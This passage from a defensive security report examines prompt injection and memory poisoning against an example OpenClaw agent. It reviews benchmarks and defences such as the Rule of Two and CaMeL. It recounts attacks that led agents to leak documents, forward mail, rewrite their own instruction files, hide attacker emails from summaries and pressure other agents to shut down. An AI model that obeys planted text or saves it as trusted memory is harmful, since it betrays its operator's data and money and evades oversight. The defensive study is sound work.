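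Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers worth using against unsophisticated attacks. That seems right for the example agent, because many of the strangers who attack it will probably copy a known method.

### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these tests. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, invited the public to attack 13 models, and 464 people made about 272,000 attempts. Each participant wrote text for one place in a prepared conversation, such as an email or a code comment. The model then had one turn to respond, during which it could make several tool calls. Participants could read the response and revise their text as often as they liked. The tools were not live; in the scenarios about general tools, for instance, another model simulated the results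 or the software returned prepared ones.

All 13 models failed some of the time. Attacks succeeded on between 0.5% of attempts (Claude Opus 4.5) and 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios.

Dziemian and colleagues describe these rates as an upper bound for a single turn, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call they needed. A stranger attacking the example agent would know much less. But "upper bound" seems too strong, because the scoring also made success harder. In most scenarios the model had to hide the attack in its final reply as well as carry it out, so an attack that emptied the wallet would have counted as a failure if the agent then told the operator.

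More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. The researchers think a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

They also replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model. The 44 that had worked against Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others, depending on the model. An attacker who doesn't know which model an agent uses could therefore start with attacks that work against the most resistant one.

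The same experiment shows how much a success rate depends on the test. Opus 4.5 failed against 0.5% of attempts in the competition and 2.5% of the replayed attacks. In another Gray Swan benchmark, a single attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The attacks in the last two tests were stronger on average because the testers had already discarded most of the weak ones.

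### Results for newer models

Developers usually publish a system card with each new model, describing how they tested it. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 on a Gray Swan benchmark. A single prompt injection attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The rates for the previous model, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%.

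OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark contains 1,810 attacks selected from competitions earlier in the year. Their writers had adapted to the models in those competitions but had no chance to adapt to Astra. Given the results in *The Attacker Moves Second*, low rates on a fixed set of attacks are encouraging but not conclusive.

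Astra's reported rate is about four times Opus 5's, but the two tests evidently differed in some way, since GPT-5.6 Sol has a rate of 27.0% in OpenAI's card and 20.0% in Anthropic's. Opus 5 probably did better, by an uncertain margin.

OpenAI's internal tests give much lower attack success rates. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%, making successful attacks about 18 times rarer. It also resisted 99.99% of attempts by a user to override higher-ranking instructions. But OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and used GPT-Red's evaluations for these tests, so the results may partly reflect Astra's familiarity with GPT-Red's attacks. Gray Swan's benchmark is probably better evidence.

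Another of OpenAI's tests resembles an attack by other agents. The model had an ordinary browsing task but could reach a simulated message board whose posts encouraged it to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the posts' instructions in 52% of runs. Astra read or used the board in 27% of runs and never followed them.

Results also depend on the software around the model. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. With extended reasoning turned on, 31.5% of attack attempts succeeded without Anthropic's extra safeguards and 0.5% succeeded with them, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic ran these tests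 on its own software, and an operator who connects the same model to OpenClaw may not get those safeguards.

### OpenClaw with six models

Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, tested OpenClaw itself with six models. They used a fixed set of 47 attack scenarios, each with up to three conversation turns, so the attacks didn't adapt to each model. OpenClaw could make real tool calls, but the test software intercepted requests to outside servers and redirected attempts to write to system directories.

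| Model | Attacks blocked | Response to instructions hidden in a file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | Refused |
| Qwen3 Max | 68.1% | Refused |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 48.9% | Inconsistent |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7% | Followed them |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4% | Followed them |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0% | Followed them |

Shan and colleagues conclude that the choice of model is an important security decision. The last column supports this, although it covers only one scenario, in which the agent had to summarise a file. The percentages are harder to interpret because many of the other scenarios are direct requests, such as to read a system log or run an encoded command. A model that carries out such a request hasn't necessarily confused a stranger's text with the operator's, because the operator might want the log. The percentages mostly show how often each model refuses risky requests, and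 such refusals would also help against a thief using the operator's account.

### Small local models

Running the model at home avoids sending files to a model provider, but one journalist's experiment suggests it could make prompt injection easier. For Android Authority's *I hacked my own computer using OpenClaw and it was terrifyingly easy* (2026), Robert Triggs ran OpenClaw on a Raspberry Pi, with the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on his gaming PC. He gave the agent a spare Gmail account and some fake documents, and told it to summarise new emails every five minutes.

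Triggs then emailed the agent from an unknown address and asked for bank details. It searched the documents folder, found a fake bank statement and sent it to him. With later emails, he got it to delete the folder and run a script from the internet. The agent's tools were live, and he needed no special knowledge of the model.

Triggs also tried some small commercial models. GPT-4o mini was just as obedient. GPT-5 Nano asked for confirmation first, and two of Google's Flash models wouldn't delete files or run scripts without confirmation, although both looked for the financial documents. Triggs doesn't report how many times he tried each attack, so these results are anecdotal and don't show how often any of the models fail.

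In the competition's replay experiment, 53% of the attacks worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model with 235 billion parameters, and 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Neither Dziemian and colleagues nor Shan and colleagues tested an open model small enough for an ordinary gaming PC. It would be surprising if an 8-billion-parameter model resisted these attacks as well as Opus 4.5 did, but size isn't the only factor. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did better in the competition than the older Nova 1 Premier.

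An operator who wants both privacy and resistance to prompt injection could use the local model only for private files and send issues filed by strangers to a stronger remote model that cannot access those files.

### A thousand attempts

Suppose an attack succeeds 0.5% of the time and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^n

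For 1,000 attempts, this is 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99.3%. The attacker has a better than even chance after only 139.

An attacker can easily make repeated attempts against the example agent because its channels are always open and it reads strangers' issues without waiting for the operator. A person who received a thousand suspicious messages would become more careful, but if each issue starts a new session, the model processes the thousandth with no information about the other 999.

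Real attempts are not independent, however. This table compares the formula with measured results, including figures for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts, if independent | Repeated attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 99.2% after 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface without safeguards | 17.8% | Almost 100% after 200 | 78.6% |
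| Claude Opus 4.8, later Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 7.2% after 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, later Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 3.0% after 15 | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates every time, probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. If an attack never works in half of all situations and works 1% of the time in the other half, its average success rate is 0.5%. But after 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is only about 50%, because extra attempts achieve nothing in the first half. VentureBeat reports an extreme case, in which 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed.

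Learning may instead raise the success rate, because an attacker who discovers what nearly worked can improve the next attempt. In the competition, the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, but for several models it rose sharply between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants had found an effective strategy and begun to reuse it. One template, which told the model that it was in a simulation with a special control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes.

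An attacker can also practise without sending the example agent anything. OpenClaw is open source, so they can install a copy, connect it to the same model and try attacks until one works. They won't know the operator's private instructions, and the attack may not work every time. But the operator might see only one strange issue, because the earlier attempts were made on the attacker's copy.

### When a lower rate helps

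An attack success rate of 0.2% is still much better than 5%, especially if something else limits the damage. If the agent can only summarise issues, and the worst result of a successful attack is a false statement in a summary, the harm falls in proportion to the success rate. A thousand attempts would produce about 50 false summaries at 5% and about two at 0.2%.

The repository token is different because an attacker needs to steal it only once, so a lower success rate mainly delays the theft. If attempts were independent, the attacker would need an average of 200 attempts at a success rate of 0.5%, and 500 at 0.2%. Without a limit on issues, a script could send either number in an afternoon. If the gateway let the agent read only ten issues from strangers a day, the lower rate would raise the average time to theft from 20 days to 50, giving the operator an extra month to notice the strange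 issues and block them. An attacker who had practised on a copy might need only a day, so the process that reads issues still shouldn't have the token.

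## How does untrusted text gain authority after it has been read?

An agent can refuse every instruction in a stranger's issue and still save part of the issue in its own notes or settings. When the agent later reads that text, there may be nothing to show that a stranger wrote it.

*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides memory poisoning into three stages. The agent first saves something derived from hostile text. In a later session, the software retrieves it and puts it in the model's context. The model then acts on it. The saved text doesn't have to match the original, because a summary can keep the attacker's meaning without the original wording.

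OpenClaw has many places where text can wait. Shapira and colleagues describe most of them in the setup for *Agents of Chaos*.

| Where the text waits | When it returns |
|---|---|
| Instruction files, such as `SOUL.md` (the agent's character and limits) and `USER.md` (facts about the operator) | On every turn |
| `MEMORY.md`, the long-term memory | In every session, including scheduled ones |
| Daily notes | In a new conversation with the operator, or when the agent searches its memory |
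| `HEARTBEAT.md`, a checklist of recurring tasks | Every 30 minutes by default |
| Scheduled jobs | At the time in the schedule |
| Logs | When somebody asks the agent to investigate a fault |

The agent can edit the instruction and memory files. This lets it learn the operator's preferences, but it can also read a stranger's text and then, in the same session, rewrite the instructions for later sessions.

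### From an issue to a payment

Suppose a stranger files an issue in the example agent's repository about a broken download link. In the same issue, the stranger falsely claims that the project's hosting company has a new payment address, and gives their own.

1. On Monday, the operator asks for a summary of new issues. The agent reads the issue and accurately reports what it claims.
2. The agent saves a daily note: "Hosting company has a new payment address", followed by the address. The note doesn't mention the issue.
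3. During the week, a background process copies the note into long-term memory.
4. The following Monday, the operator starts a new session and asks the agent to pay the hosting bill. The agent finds the address in its memory and requests a payment to the stranger.

Checking the sender doesn't help, because the operator did ask for the payment. A classifier that looks for hidden instructions may find nothing, because the issue and the note only state a false fact. Starting a new session normally clears untrusted text, but here the new session loads the memory automatically.

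Reading issues in an isolated session leaves a similar gap if the results come back without a label. *BrokenClaw Part 1* (veganmosfet, 2026) describes how OpenClaw processes new Gmail messages in a separate session and then posts a summary to the main session as a system event. An attacker's claim could therefore reach the main session in a message that appears to come from the software.

Requiring a signed command for payments stops this attack only if the operator gets the address from a source other than the agent. An operator who asks the agent for the address and copies it into the command will sign a valid payment to the stranger. A list of approved recipients that the agent can't edit is safer.

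### Emails that the agent had rejected

The agent can lose the warning attached to untrusted text, as well as the record of where the text came from. Walsh, who works for the security company IronCore Labs, found this in *Pwning OpenClaw and Other Agents with Prompt Laundering*, published in August 2026. His test agent ran OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and summarised new emails every hour.

Walsh first tried a long list of ordinary prompt injections, all of which failed. The agent described several as suspicious and called one a "cute little prompt-injection test wrapped in a poem". But it saved parts of the same emails in its daily notes without the warnings. One note was a to-do item about using the attacker's address to archive emails with attachments.

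Over several days, Walsh then sent emails claiming that the attacker's address was the victim's own second account and counted as "internal". He rarely needed more than four emails to establish a claim. After the third email, the agent added this one to both `MEMORY.md` and `USER.md` without waiting for dreaming, an optional OpenClaw feature that copies recurring facts from the daily notes into long-term memory every few days.

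Walsh could now send orders from that address. The agent changed its email script to forward all new messages to him, and changed its own instructions so that the hourly summaries left his emails out.

IronCore Labs sells security products and benefits from alarm about agents, but Walsh is open about the limits of his test. He read the agent's logs to learn why his first orders had failed, which a real attacker couldn't have done. The hourly summaries also gave the victim several chances to notice. He describes one success on one installation and gives no success rate. He predicts that the attack should work on any major agent, but he had yet to test the others.

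When Walsh, playing the victim, deleted a suspicious email, its contents stayed in the transcripts and daily notes, though a person would reasonably think that deleting the email had dealt with it. This is the most useful finding, and it doesn't depend on the final theft.

### New channels, rules and schedules

An attacker can also get the agent to change its settings. Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* describes a demonstration from February 2026 in which an employee had connected OpenClaw, running GPT-5.2, to Slack and Google Workspace. The agent read a document with instructions hidden below ordinary business text. It followed them by adding a Telegram bot that the attacker had prepared, with the attacker's account on the allowlist.

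From then on, the gateway accepted the attacker's messages because the attacker had chosen what was on the allowlist in its configuration, even though the allowlist check itself worked correctly.

The attacker then used the new channel to have the agent create a scheduled task in Windows. Every two minutes, the task rewrote `SOUL.md` with an instruction to fetch further orders from the attacker's server. Removing the Telegram bot or restoring `SOUL.md` would not end the attack, because the task would soon rewrite the file again.

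Zenity Labs, the research arm of a security company, withheld the exact text of the injection, so other researchers can't easily repeat the test. Its claim that changing the model would make no material difference seems too strong, given that models differ considerably in other tests and GPT-5.4 resisted many of Walsh's direct attacks.

An attacker may not need a new chat channel. HiddenLayer's *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants Like OpenClaw* describes a web page that leads the agent to write the attacker's instructions into `HEARTBEAT.md`. The agent would reread them 48 times a day at the default interval.

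In case 10 of *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher who didn't own the agent persuaded it to write a "constitution" with him for its Discord server. The agent saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document on GitHub, so he could change the agent's rules without touching its files again.

He later added "holidays" with special rules. On one of them, "Agents' Security Test Day", the agent was supposed to make other agents shut down. When the researcher reminded it to check the constitution, it sent another agent a manipulative email. It also removed people from the server after he added a table of banned members, and it gave other agents the link without being asked.

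An operator reviewing this agent's memory would have found the same link before and after each change to the linked text. The agent should instead save a copy or hash of the approved text, as with an issue a collaborator has approved.

### Logs

Logs often quote text from outside, though people usually treat them as the software's own record of what happened. Eye Security's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026) explains how outsiders got text into the logs of an exposed gateway. If a WebSocket connection closed early, OpenClaw logged two client-supplied headers, `Origin` and `User-Agent`, without cleaning or shortening them. Eye Security inserted almost 14,800 characters this way.

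Eye Security built an attack that imitated the log's format so that the planted text looked like separate entries. The attack didn't work reliably. In one test, the agent read the entries and warned its user about a possible prompt injection.

According to GitHub's *OpenClaw log poisoning (indirect prompt injection) via WebSocket headers* (2026), the risk arises only if a language model later reads the logs. With this flaw fixed, the example agent would still read some logs that strangers can influence. For example, when it tests a contributor's code, that code can print whatever the contributor likes in the results.

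### *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*

The most detailed experiment on payments, *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), predates OpenClaw. It studied ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and use social media. ElizaOS kept its conversation history in one database shared by all users and platforms.

The researchers gave an agent a wallet and an account on X, then posted a reply asking it to send 0.001 ether to another address. The agent complied, first on a test network and then with real money. Putting outside text inside data tags, with a warning not to obey it, stopped this attack.

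They then planted a memory through Discord. Their message contained an invented conversation in ElizaOS's own format, with instructions to send transfers to the attacker's address, and ended with a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered only the question but saved the whole message. When a user on X later made a genuine transfer request, the agent retrieved the false history and sent test coins to the attacker, who had never written to it on X.

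To measure the problem, the researchers built CrAIBench, a benchmark with 166 simulated blockchain tasks. They compared instructions in fetched data with instructions in a planted memory, using three versions of the system prompt. The default version had no specific defence, the second added security warnings, and the third required the user's confirmation for transactions. These are the results for basic operations such as transfers, with 50 attacks of each kind per row:

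| Model and system prompt | Attacks through fetched data | Attacks through memory | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, default | 0% | 80% | 21 of 25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, warnings | 0% | 48% | 22 of 25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, confirmation | 0% | 18% | 12 of 25 |
| GPT-4o, default | 76% | 100% | 22 of 25 |
| GPT-4o, warnings | 54% | 90% | 21 of 25 |
| GPT-4o, confirmation | 6% | 28% | 2 of 25 |

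Claude 3.7 Sonnet blocked every attack through fetched data but, under the default prompt, followed most of the planted memories. Its resistance to ordinary prompt injection was therefore a poor predictor of how it would treat text presented as its own memories.

Confirmation helped against both kinds of attack, but with it GPT-4o completed only 2 of the 25 normal tasks. This probably overstates how much confirmation would disrupt normal work, because an agent that stops to ask a question may fail a simulated task when nobody is there to answer. A real operator might answer in a few seconds.

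A confirmation rule in the prompt is also easier to evade than one in software. In one set of tasks about voting, CrAIBench planted a memory stating that the vote was already approved and needed no confirmation. In the tasks that included voting, GPT-4o mini followed planted memories 89% of the time with the confirmation prompt and 85% without it.

Training worked better in a smaller test. Patlan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on examples that included planted memories. This cut the success rate of 121 attacks on simple tasks from 85.1% to 1.7%. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and *The Attacker Moves Second* found that another trained defence with a similarly low attack success rate failed against almost every attack adapted to it.

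### How often would the whole attack succeed?

CrAIBench put the planted memories directly into the model's context. Its rates therefore measure only the last stage, after the agent has saved the text and the software has retrieved it. The chance of a complete attack is

P(saved) × P(retrieved, if saved) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

If these probabilities were 60%, 50% and 80%, the attack would succeed 24% of the time. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a similar warning about another study, which tests writing and later use separately.

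An operator's agent might be most vulnerable to memory poisoning when it is new and has few memories of its own. Automation Switch's *How AI Agent Memory Gets Poisoned*, a secondary source, reports an attack that planted its records in the agent's memory more than 95% of the time and achieved its goal 70% of the time. It adds that a later study by Sunil and colleagues found much lower success rates when the agent already had genuine memories.

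Other recent work suggests that attackers can overcome some of these obstacles. Das, Piet and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo*, describe an attack in which a single email plants a memory that stays inactive until the user discusses a sensitive topic such as money. The attacker doesn't need to know when that will happen. *MemPoison* (2026) examines systems that save only selected facts and presents attacks designed to survive that selection.

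The agent's design also affects the risk. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that agents designed to save and retrieve memories more aggressively were easier to exploit, and that existing defences against prompt injection didn't cover these attacks. *Bad Memory* (2026) found that the success of attacks and how long their effects lasted varied widely with the system, the model and the attacker's goal, so a single percentage is unlikely to describe the risk to the example agent.

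According to Automation Switch, Microsoft found, over 60 days, 50 distinct attempts to influence AI assistants' memories for promotion. That count doesn't show how many succeeded, and promoting a product is much less harmful than redirecting a payment.

### A short list of permitted settings

MITRE's OpenClaw investigation lists changes to an agent's configuration as a common technique. Until version 2026.4.23, OpenClaw tried to prevent dangerous changes with a list of settings that the agent couldn't edit through its `gateway` tool. According to GitHub's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), the developers maintained this list by hand, and it fell behind as they added new settings. A manipulated agent could therefore change how the gateway ran commands, forwarded credentials or used its memory, and the changes would survive a restart.

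The allowlist that replaced it lets the agent use this tool to edit only some prompt and model settings and the rules about when someone in a group has to mention the bot. The gateway tool rejects all other edits, including edits to new settings that the developers haven't considered. If they forget to update the list, the agent may be less convenient to use, but it doesn't gain a dangerous permission.

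The allowlist applies even in the owner's own sessions, because the developers don't treat the model as a trusted party. As a result, an operator can no longer ask the agent to add a chat channel through this tool and has to add it by hand. The allowlist doesn't protect `SOUL.md` or the memory files, and an agent with an unrestricted shell may be able to edit the configuration file directly. An attacker could also exploit some of the permitted settings, for instance by getting the agent to switch to a model that is easier to manipulate.

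### What the remedies cost

Protecting memory is harder than protecting the configuration, because an agent that can't save anything new is much less useful. There are four main remedies.

| Remedy | How it works | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Each memory keeps its source and trust level, including after a summary | One untrusted memory lowers the level of the whole session |
| Write permission | A session that has read untrusted text can't write to trusted memory | The agent can't use what it learns from issues in other work |
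| Review | The operator approves each change | It takes time, and approval can become a habit |
| Expiry | The software deletes a memory after a fixed time | The agent forgets things that are still true |

Labels follow from the lowest-source rule, but if every session loads one untrusted memory, no session can request a payment. The software should therefore load only trusted memories by default and fetch the others for tasks that need them. Labels are also weak if only the model reads them. CrAIBench put a marker before each planted memory identifying it as data, not instructions, and the attacks still often worked.

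Write permission is simpler to apply. The example agent could keep its notes on issues in a separate file that only the issue-summarising task can read. That task could still detect that two strangers had reported the same bug, but a false payment address would never reach the operator's other sessions. Walsh suggests keeping all untrusted text out of memory if possible, but doubts that this is possible, because an agent would then have no memory of the documents people send to its user.

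Review catches some attacks that software can't. Walsh points out that a model has no way to verify whether an unfamiliar email address belongs to its user, who would know immediately. But few people remember a hosting company's payment address, so they might approve a false one. Reviewing 20 new memories a day at ten seconds each would also take the operator about 20 hours a year. Limiting review to memories that affect money, identity or permissions would make careful review easier.

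Expiry works best for untrusted notes. If the example agent deleted them after three days, the stranger's address would be gone before the next bill. But the attacker could file another issue, so repetition by strangers shouldn't delay a note's expiry or make it more likely to enter long-term memory. The operator's preferences can stay until the operator changes them.

The operator can test these controls with a harmless false fact. For example, they can file an issue from a spare account saying that the project's mascot is a heron, ask the agent to summarise the issue, and then ask it what the mascot is in a new session a week later. If the agent says it is a heron without mentioning the issue, a stranger's claim has become part of its trusted memory.

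Cleaning the memory files may not be enough after a real attack. Even after such a cleanup, the email script in Walsh's test would have kept forwarding messages, and the Windows task in Zenity Labs' demonstration would have rewritten `SOUL.md`. The Hacker News reports that Microsoft advises having a plan to rebuild the system. For the example agent, this means keeping a clean copy of its instructions, memory, configuration, scripts and schedules on a device that the agent can't reach, and replacing its access tokens before restarting it.

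## How can software enforce the trust levels?

Somebody will eventually write an issue that fools the model. Even then, the example agent should be unable to publish the repository token, empty the wallet or send a tax return to a stranger. To prevent these actions, software outside the model has to apply fixed rules to the model's tool calls, regardless of any justification in the model's output.

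### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The simplest way to limit the harm is to avoid giving one agent a dangerous combination of abilities. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", names three abilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can use an agent that has all three to steal the data. Willison points out that the communication channel can be hard to notice. For example, an agent can leak data by loading an image or offering a link, because the web address can contain the stolen text. Companies usually respond to such attacks by blocking the channel in their own products, but they can't do that for someone who has combined tools from several sources.

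The trifecta covers data theft, but a stranger who gets the example agent to send its 500 dollars doesn't need private data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the rule that Jin and colleagues accuse OpenClaw of breaking, is broader and limits an agent to two of three properties within one session: processing untrustworthy inputs (A), accessing sensitive systems or private data (B), and changing things or communicating externally (C). If a task needs all three, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or the operator needs another reliable check.

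The example agent currently has all three in any session that reads outside text, because the shell, token and wallet are always available. The operator can fix this differently for each input.

| Input | Properties the task needs | How to avoid having all three |
|---|---|---|
| Chat with the operator | B and C, because the operator wants the agent to use files and accounts | Send pasted pages and forwarded messages to another session |
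| Repository issues | A, because strangers write them | Give the session that reads issues no shell, token or wallet |
| On-chain messages | B and C, for payments | Accept only commands that the operator signed, and keep memos and token names away from the model |

An agent can also change its properties during a session. In Meta's example, an agent first browses the internet without private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens an internal system. Hostile text from the internet may still be in its context, but the agent can no longer send anything out.

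The rule helps spot bad designs, but it is crude. An agent without sensitive access can still post abuse under the operator's name, and Meta acknowledges that a summary can contain false information. Counting each session's properties separately can also miss connections between sessions. If the session that reads issues can write to a memory file that the payment session loads, the two sessions together have all three properties.

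### One malicious comment in four designs

Suppose the operator pays 20 dollars for useful bug reports. In issue 52, a user describes a crash and gives a wallet address for the reward. A stranger then adds a comment containing two attacks. The *token request* is an instruction to the agent to copy the repository token into a public reply. The *false address* is the stranger's own wallet address, presented as the reporter's new one. The operator asks the agent to summarise the issue and pay the reporter.

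Four designs would handle this request differently.

| Design | Component | What it sees | What it may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | The agent | The request and the issue | Use the shell, token and wallet |
| Separate agents | Issue agent | The issue | Send the operator a summary |
| | Main agent | The operator's messages | Use the token and wallet |
| Reader without tools | Reader | The issue | Fill in a form |
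| | Main agent | The request and the completed form | Use the token and wallet |
| CaMeL | Quarantined model | The issue | Return a value, such as an address |
| | Privileged model | The request | Write a program |
| | Interpreter | The program and its data | Run the program and refuse tool calls |

With one agent, whether either trap succeeds depends on how well the model resists it. A good model might refuse the token request, which looks suspicious, but still accept the false address, because people do change wallets.

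With separate agents, the token request fails because the issue agent has no token to copy. The two agents need separate credentials, and preferably separate gateways and operating-system accounts. Otherwise, the issue agent may be able to reach the main agent's files. The false address is still a problem if the main agent receives the issue agent's summary, or if the operator copies the address from it into a payment request.

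Messages between agents need their own trust level. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a flaw in OpenClaw, which stored a message from another agent as though a user had typed it. An attacker who manipulated one agent could therefore use it to instruct any agent it could contact. The developers fixed this by recording where each message came from and adding a short note to the text the model reads. Only the record lets software enforce a rule, because the model may not follow the note.

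A reader without tools can send the main agent only a few fields, such as the kind of report and the affected version. Ordinary software checks each answer against a list of permitted values and discards anything else. The token request fails again, because none of the fields can hold a sentence. A fooled reader might label the crash as a question, but a field with four possible values can carry at most two bits of information.

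A wallet address doesn't suit this design, because software can only check that the address has the right format, and the stranger's address would pass that check too. Fixed fields work best when there are few possible values and a wrong one does little harm. The reader can still write an ordinary summary for the operator, as long as the summary doesn't pass through the main agent.

### How CaMeL handles the false address

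CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system, builds on a design Willison proposed in 2023. A *privileged* model plans the work and uses the tools without seeing untrusted text. A *quarantined* model reads that text but has no tools. Software stores the quarantined model's answers, and the privileged model refers to them by name.

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) reports that the DeepMind researchers found a gap in Willison's design. An attacker can't choose the tools, but can still fool the quarantined model into returning a false value, which the privileged model then uses. The false address in issue 52 would work this way.

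CaMeL deals with this by tracking where values come from:

1. The privileged model reads only the operator's request and writes a program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When a step involves understanding untrusted text, the quarantined model reads the text and returns a value.
3. The interpreter keeps a record of each value's sources and of who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their records.
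4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy.

For the operator's request, the program might look like this:

```
issue   = get_issue(52)
summary = ask_quarantined("Summarise this issue", issue)
address = ask_quarantined("Find the reporter's wallet address", issue)
send_to_operator(summary)
pay(20, address)
```

The token request has no effect because the program never reads the token or posts a reply. The false address might fool the quarantined model, but the interpreter records that the address came from a public issue. If the policy allows payments only to trusted recipients, the interpreter stops and asks the operator. It would also stop for the reporter's genuine address, because that came from the same issue.

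This applies the lowest-source rule to individual values instead of a whole session. The address is untrusted, but the amount is still trusted because the operator chose it.

The design can also help with privacy. The quarantined model's task is simpler, so a small model on the operator's own computer may be good enough. The company that runs the privileged model would then see the request but not the files. A small model may be easier to fool, but in this role it can't call tools, and the interpreter still treats its answers as untrusted.

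### CaMeL's security and its cost

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reran CaMeL on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated workplace software. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed only 18 of 48 ordinary task runs (37.5%) with each of the two models tested. Turning the policies off roughly doubled the number completed and let some attacks through. The 48 runs came from only 16 tasks, so the exact percentage may not apply to other work.

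Garby and colleagues also worked out which part of the design stops which attacks. The benchmark pairs the 16 tasks with nine attacks, making 144 combinations. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool or file that a program for the user's task would never use, as with the token request, so planning before reading is usually enough to stop it. In the other 47, the program already includes something the attacker can misuse, as with the false address. Only these 47 test whether CaMeL tracks and checks values properly, so an overall success rate can make the tracking look better than it is.

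Several later systems also control how information flows through an agent. TypeGuard, which uses the type system of the programming language Haskell, blocked all 105 attacks on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. Its developers found a similar drop in completed tasks, from 15 of 21 without policies to eight with them. CaMeL completed seven under the same conditions. TACIT, which uses the language Scala, resisted all but one of 1,926 attack trials.

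Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without its policies and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Randori's programs can endorse a particular untrusted value, and the model decides whether they will before it reads any untrusted text. In both successful attacks, the agent's task was to pay whatever bill a file described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, both attacks failed, but the agent couldn't do the genuine task either.

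CaMeL's developers reported two successful attacks in their own tests, one of which involved the same kind of payment. The other was a scoring artefact, because the benchmark counted a harmless quotation from hotel reviews as a successful attack.

These systems therefore share a limit that better engineering probably won't remove. If the operator asks the agent to follow the steps in issue 52 and reproduce the crash, the privileged model can't write the steps into its program without reading the issue. In two of the reruns without policies, CaMeL's model got around this by writing a program in which the file's text determined which of all the tools to call, and the attacks succeeded. It is safer for the reader to extract the steps and the operator to approve them. The agent can then run them in a container with no private files or network access.

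The wording of a request matters for the same reason. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with attacks that adapted to them. Some that restricted the agent's actions still gave protection, although most of the ten were insecure or made the agent much less useful. Attacks succeeded much more often when users told the agent to do whatever the content said instead of naming an action. "Summarise issue 52" is therefore a safer request than "deal with issue 52".

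Tracking can also miss leaks. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when the program changes it on a branch that depends on a secret. But if a program leaves a flag unchanged because a bank balance is high, the flag reveals something about the balance while CaMeL still treats it as public. An attacker who can't influence the program would struggle to exploit this, because the program would have to contain such a branch already.

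CaMeL is also slower than simpler defences, according to *ToolFence* (2026). *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to several cooperating agents, which may eventually make CaMeL easier to combine with separate credentials. Willison says CaMeL doesn't currently help people who assemble their own agents from ready-made tools. The example agent's operator could more easily use a main agent with a separate reader that has no tools, and enter payment addresses by hand after checking them with the recipient.

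### Approvals that show what will happen

CaMeL and the Rule of Two both sometimes rely on a person's approval, which is only useful if the person knows what they are approving. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe how IBM researchers tested a commercial assistant that fixes GitHub issues. The assistant started work when a maintainer tagged an issue, and its developers said that anyone who did so was consenting to "any and all actions performed by the agent". But an attacker could hide instructions in a link with no visible text, so the maintainer approved an issue that looked harmless, while the assistant also read the hidden instructions.

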